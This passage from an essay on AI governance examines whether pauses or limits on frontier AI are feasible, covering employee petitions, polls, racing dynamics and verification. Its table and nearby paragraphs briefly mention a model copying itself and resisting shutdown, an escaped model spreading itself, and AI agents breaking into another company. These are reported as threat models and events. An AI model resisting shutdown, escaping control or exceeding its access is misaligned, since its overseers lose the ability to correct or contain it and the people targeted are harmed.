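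The July 2026 petition is the best evidence that moderate proposals win support. Zvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the drafters asked only for preparation, spoke of "pacing" instead of a pause, and didn't spell out the danger of extinction, so people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was. In the first day or so, 1,224 people signed, including about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Dean Ball, who had dismissed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as too vague, also signed, but he had joined OpenAI by then, so the wording may not be the only reason.

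Soares thought the statement's signers were "softpedaling". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising its potential benefits to commuters. Zvi thought some of this criticism was too harsh and that the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. Both may be right, since a statement that works well for building a coalition can still describe its members' fears poorly.

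It is worse when moderates gain credibility by attacking people who speak more plainly. In his January essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism" and criticised people who talked about AI in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi accuses him of "narrowing the window of potential actions" to look like the sensible middle. He also quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that the AI industry portrays its critics as "crazy weirdos" without naming them, so nobody can check whether the description is fair.

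Amodei argued in his defence that extreme demands cause a backlash, and that governments should interfere as little as they can while still solving the problem. Zvi concedes part of this. He thinks the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and that some proposed laws covered models that were too small. But poor wording doesn't make a prediction false, and eight months later Amodei himself wanted a slowdown because of dangers that the people he had criticised had been describing for years.

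A moderate tone can also mislead outsiders about what experts believe. According to Népszava's *Átveheti az internet feletti hatalmat az AI akár 6-12 hónapon belül*, Jacob Coxon said that many leaders and senior researchers try to sound measured in the press but talk about their fears in private. If so, an official who judges the danger by how calm the experts sound would underestimate how worried they are.

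### Why people distrust insiders too

Amodei's critics included others in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to a few "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, but his point doesn't depend on his motives. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that outside audits would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies' commitments were settled and public.

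Others saw Amodei's warning as marketing. Brian Roemmele, an AI entrepreneur quoted in The Week, called it "the IPO story in essay form", meaning that Anthropic was selling itself to investors as the responsible company. But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* pointed out that the warning could lower the price of Anthropic's shares or delay their sale. Altman said it was a bad moment for OpenAI to go public. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO about two months later, so the warning can't have ruined its plans.

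A warning is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere person is more likely to give it than an insincere one. If you start out thinking Amodei is as likely to be sincere as not, and that a sincere chief executive would be three times as likely as an insincere one to publish such an essay just before selling shares, you should end up 75% confident that he means it. If you think both would be equally likely to publish it because it is good marketing, the essay is no evidence of his sincerity. Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing, because he resigned and later promised to donate his equity.

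A harder question is why a company that believes its own warnings doesn't stop. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argues that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on AI that builds its own successors. She thinks the company could still be extremely valuable by helping customers use its existing models.

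The usual answer is that a company that stops alone falls behind. As in the stag hunt, someone can sincerely fear a race and still join it if everyone else is racing. That answer is weaker against Olson than against someone who wants Anthropic to close, because under her proposal Anthropic would keep its customers and lose mainly its place at the frontier. Amodei thinks it matters a great deal who is at the frontier. His refusal to stop is therefore weak evidence that he is insincere, but it shows that he would rather keep going than stop alone. Thornhill notes in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said the companies can't be trusted on safety.

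### What the public thinks

The public seems less sceptical of slowing down than many of the people who decide which proposals are serious. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In the exchanges that Zvi collected about the 2025 book, Oliver Habryka said many people he met wanted more than Yudkowsky did, such as an immediate ban on AI image generators. Critics who call a halt to superintelligence extreme may be judging it against opinion in their own profession.

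Still, a poll is weak evidence of political will. People who say AI is moving too fast haven't chosen a remedy or accepted higher prices, slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. They may also care more about other issues. If one in 20 of that 64% would change their vote over AI, they would make up about 3% of adults, and a well-funded opponent might outweigh them.

The 2023 briefing at which people laughed at Doocy's question also illustrates this. Earlier in the briefing, Jean-Pierre had said that most Americans supported background checks on all gun sales and a ban on assault weapons, but that Republicans in Congress wouldn't act. A reporter objected that recent polls on assault weapons were less clear, with some showing a majority against a ban. She answered that the measures were popular in "poll after poll after poll". So apparent support may depend on which poll one reads,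 and even real support may not produce a law.

The AP-NORC result is more useful as evidence against the claim that voters would never tolerate a slowdown. AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters in the November exit poll, which suggests that the issue is also starting to affect elections.

### When is it reasonable not to listen?

Officials and editors can't study every proposal, so they need quick ways to choose among them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the people who accuse them of destroying the world have no standard argument and no single text that unites them. The three founded Mechanize, which profits from automation, but the difficulty they describe is real. Anyone who wants to examine the case for a halt must first choose a version of it, and these three chose Yudkowsky and Soares's.

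Vague proposals deserve doubt as well, because nobody can test whether they would work. The technology critic Ed Zitron complained in September that nobody had properly explained what a "slowdown" meant, and Olson called Amodei's essay vague about what to do. But gatekeepers don't apply this standard consistently. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets exact limits and deadlines, yet it was Amodei's essay that drew replies from the American president and the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

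Past predictions are another reasonable basis for deciding whose proposals to take seriously. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, two of Trump's advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, announced that events had refuted such forecasts. Within about a year, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and were doing research tasks that would take a skilled person days.

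If past errors disqualify Yudkowsky, they should also count against sceptics, who have made bad forecasts too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that since 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted, with each new generation of models, that AI would become much more intelligent. This is Alexander's side of a heated argument, and Pinker says his own main contribution has been reasonable arguments against the danger.

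Gatekeepers can also ask for evidence that nobody could supply in time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels delayed regulation by insisting that the evidence wasn't strong enough yet. A request for more evidence can be honest or a delaying tactic, and it is hard to tell which from its wording. Asking the sceptic in advance what evidence would be enough helps.

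## Can calling a measure impossible make it so?

Calling a limit on AI development impossible can help make it so, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. When influential people say a limit is impossible, rival governments may trust each other less, funders may drop the preparatory work, and supporters may keep quiet because they think they are alone.

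### Expecting the other side to race

Carlsmith warns that "prophecies here can be self-fulfilling" when each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In his stag hunt, a government needs to be about 57% confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If a prediction of Chinese cheating lowered Washington's confidence from 65% to 50%, Washington would race when it had been willing to slow down. A drop from 30% to 20% would change nothing, because Washington would have raced anyway. If American officials make the prediction in public, Beijing also learns that Washington is likely to race, so its own confidence falls.

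Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that a country's conduct influences how likely its adversary is to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this to China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first, which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

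American companies helped spread the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the two countries began as "a fiction" and largely remains one, because the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. That argument became harder to maintain in September 2026, when the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu publicly compared Anthropic's lead to Hitler getting the bomb. But his post doesn't show whether American talk of a race persuaded people like him or they had thought this way all along.

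People may also overestimate how selfish others are. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies, with 2,615 participants, in which people overestimated how strongly others believe that one person's gain is another's loss. Governments may judge their rivals more accurately because they have intelligence agencies, though it is also those agencies' job to worry about the worst case.

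Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts that expectations about rivals matter much. In a comment under Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he argues that an AI catastrophe would kill the developers along with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI would also be widely shared. He concludes that each lab picks the pace it thinks best, and that labs differ because they disagree about the facts. If he is right, predicting that China will race does little harm, and only evidence about the danger will change anyone's behaviour. His account fits President Trump fairly well but Amodei less well, since Amodei ties the size of an American slowdown to China's progress.

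### Tools that nobody builds

A forecast can also come true because it discourages preparation. Suppose a verification programme costs c and would be worth v if governments later wanted a limit, which has a probability p. The programme is worth funding if

p × v > c

Suppose a way to verify limits on AI development would cost $1 billion to develop and be worth $100 billion when needed. It is then worth funding if its chance of working is above 1%, so someone who calls it impossible but means it has a 3% chance should still fund it. But officials who hear "impossible" will probably treat the chance as zero and fund nothing. If a crisis then makes two governments want a limit, they will have no trusted way to check compliance, the talks will fail, and the sceptics will seem to have been right.

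Something like this may already be happening with secure chips, where Scher and colleagues found little recent progress, though the engineering is also difficult.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extend the point to safety testing. Much safety research aims to detect when a model has become too dangerous to develop further, and they note that knowing this is of little use if nobody can stop. People who believe restraint is impossible therefore see less value in the tests, and with fewer good tests it is harder to show that restraint is necessary.

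### Support that people don't see

The best evidence on misjudged public opinion comes from climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked a representative sample of 6,119 Americans to guess what share of other Americans supported various climate policies (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, 2022). They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same wording. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, but the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. For example, 67% supported a carbon tax, but the average guess was 37%. Building wind and solar farms on public land had 80% support, but the average guess was 43%.

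Between 79% and 88% of the sample guessed too low, depending on the question, and the average guess was too low in every state. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but by only 5 to 12 percentage points. One possible reason is that perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind the truth, especially if opinion has changed recently and laws haven't. That could easily apply to AI.

Professionals also misjudge public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudge what their constituents want. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*, attendees at the UN Environment Assembly underestimated support for climate action about as much as the general public did. So when a well-connected official says that voters would never accept a measure,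 the official's experience may be little reason to believe it.

It is less clear that these mistakes prevent action. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Participants underestimated large percentages and overestimated small ones, which suggests that people are bad at estimating and guess too close to 50%. This can't fully explain Sparkman's results, because a pull towards 50% would not take a guess below 50%. Tiede's team also tested whether learning the true figure changes behaviour. Participants who were told that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to a conservation charity said they were more willing to give, but the information had no obvious effect on what they gave. In one of the surveys, 37% said they would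 donate and 4% did.

We also don't know which way people misjudge opinion about AI. The equivalent study would ask Americans how many others think AI is developing too fast, and compare their guesses with the 64% who said so in the AP-NORC poll. Psychologists studying willingness to use AI found that people underestimated how favourably others viewed it. If people also overestimate hostility to AI, they may think support for a slowdown is larger than it is.

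Hidden support is more plausible inside the companies, where speaking up can harm a career. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race?* proposes asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns, then organizing a conditional pledge to walk out. Such a pledge lets people show that they would act together without first having to act alone. The July petition partly did this by showing more than a thousand employees that others agreed with them, though signing it risked much less than walking out would.

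### How governments could lose the option

Feasibility also changes over time. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. The kind of restraint he has in mind is a treaty like the one his colleagues drafted.

| Development | Evidence or reasoning | Can it be undone? |
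|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Governments can't find existing chips | Smuggling; rapid growth in the number of chips in smaller countries | With difficulty |
| They can't track new chips | A few plants make nearly all of them now, but production could spread | With difficulty |
| Operators fool the monitoring | Current devices are prototypes and may not withstand a state | Yes |
| **Training limits** | | |
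| Developers train across many small sites | Large and small developers keep publishing better methods | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed range from 3-fold to 60-fold | Almost impossible |
| New approaches need less training | "Reasoning" models already improve by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Research restrictions fail | Researchers can move abroad, and states can hide programmes | With difficulty |
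| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone trains one | Nobody can prove that every copy has gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases or steals one | A few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train | Almost impossible |
| One spreads by itself | It might copy itself and resist shutdown | Almost impossible |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Investors in data centres are already counting on further progress | With difficulty |
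| AI companies gain influence | They already lobby against regulation | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Military sites are sensitive, though the US and USSR accepted nuclear inspections | Yes |
| Nobody enforces the rules | Leaders may be unwilling to threaten force | Yes |
| Geopolitics changes | More countries could develop frontier AI, or the US and China could go to war | With difficulty |

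Peter Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to undo, all of them technical. Of the four he considers reversible, three are political. Sceptics usually point to political obstacles, such as states refusing inspections, but by Barnett's account these could disappear if leaders became frightened enough.

How soon a hidden project could catch up with a paused leader depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the project has a tenth of the leader's compute, it catches up in about 25 months if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and in less than seven months if it falls 60-fold a year.

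The most serious threshold is probably the first dangerous model. Peter Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build another model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and the weights of the largest public models, at about a terabyte, fit on a cheap hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch everything that could run it. The research organisation RAND has looked at remedies as extreme as shutting down the internet to stop a model that had escaped and was spreading by itself, and even those might fail.

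By this definition the window may already be partly closed, since AI models are doing much of the work of building their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the labels in the table are one researcher's judgements, and his institute wants a halt. The labels also describe losing the ability to enforce a strict, long-lasting limit. Governments could lose that ability and still be able to slow the largest developers for a year.

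Peter Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he concludes that governments should act early. He suggests requiring new chips to report their location, renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips, and having the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are. These steps would be a small burden compared with a pause. He also suggests keeping chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept verification. If those countries included China, this could damage the trust that an agreement needs.

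### What could widen the window

Carlsmith expects some measures to become more feasible, and he thinks people rely too much on the present political climate when they judge what is possible. As AI changes more lives and evidence of specific dangers accumulates, governments may accept measures they would reject today. The Hugging Face break-in had some of this effect within months. Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War once they thought the threat was great enough.

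AI could also help design monitoring systems and check compliance. Carlsmith cautions that AI's help is less useful for restraint than for technical research, because restraint depends on decisions by people and institutions. Both countries would have to trust the AI systems that did the checking.

Political will to limit AI development may grow while technical control over it shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious effort has a 5% chance of happening this year and a 60% chance of succeeding if it happens, for an overall chance of 3%. Two years later, the figures might be 30% and 40%, for an overall chance of 12%. Two years after that, they might be 60% and 10%, and the overall chance would fall to 6%. Someone who waits for the political mood to improve could wait too long. Preparing early keeps an effort's chance of success from falling so fast.

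### What optimism can't do

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, writes in a comment on Sharpe's essay that calling a moratorium unrealistic will "make that more true", and that campaigners should therefore ask for everything they want. This makes sense for the parts of feasibility that depend on other people's willingness, but not for the rest. However confident governments are, they can't verify that someone has deleted every copy of a model. The critics of SB 1047 who said that developers couldn't recall downloaded models were right, and this would have been true even if nobody had said it.

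A failed attempt can also make things worse. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Elmore that an American pause without a firm international agreement would narrow the gap with China, leaving both countries less time for caution later. He advises campaigners to avoid intermediate goals that would make a global deal only slightly more likely but do a lot of harm if it fails. *We're not ready* argues that demanding a pause now could produce a partial one, which binds only some countries or stops large training runs while algorithms and hardware keep improving. If people then saw little benefit, they might dismiss the next proposal, even a much better one.

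Sharpe wants people to stop treating advanced AI as inevitable, but he too thinks an immediate pause is infeasible. He wants governments to agree now on the warning signs that would trigger a coordinated pause later. This would take less political will today and would give each side some reason to expect the other to stop when the time came. But a government could dispute whether a warning sign had appeared.

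### Telling the two apart

When a proposed limit on AI development fails after being called impossible, the failure doesn't show whether the forecast helped cause it or the limit would have failed anyway. To distinguish the two, it would help to see whether the outcome changes when expectations do.

A conditional offer would be a good way for governments to test whether a rival is racing out of distrust or because it wants to race. Washington could propose a slowdown that takes effect only if Beijing verifiably matches it. If China had been racing out of distrust, it should be interested. If it refused a fair and well-verified offer, it probably wanted to race all along, as pessimists claim. Acceptance would be weaker evidence, because a government that planned to cheat might also sign. Small unilateral steps could also help. If one country visibly delayed its models and the other repeatedly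 slowed down in response, the situation would look much more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments could test whether verification is feasible by funding research on the methods that Scher and Thiergart rated "Medium". If they had nothing that worked several years later, the obstacle would be technical. For public opinion, researchers could tell legislators what their constituents think about AI and see whether the legislators' votes change. Tiede's donation experiments suggest that the effect may be small, but a legislator has more to gain from following a majority than a donor does.

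Asking forecasters for their reasons also helps. Trump refuses to slow AI partly because he thinks the danger is a hoax, so a prediction that he will keep refusing doesn't depend on what anyone expects of China. Amodei's main practical objection to a pause is that China would carry on and nobody could verify whether it had stopped. That objection could weaken if people tested it instead of treating it as settled.
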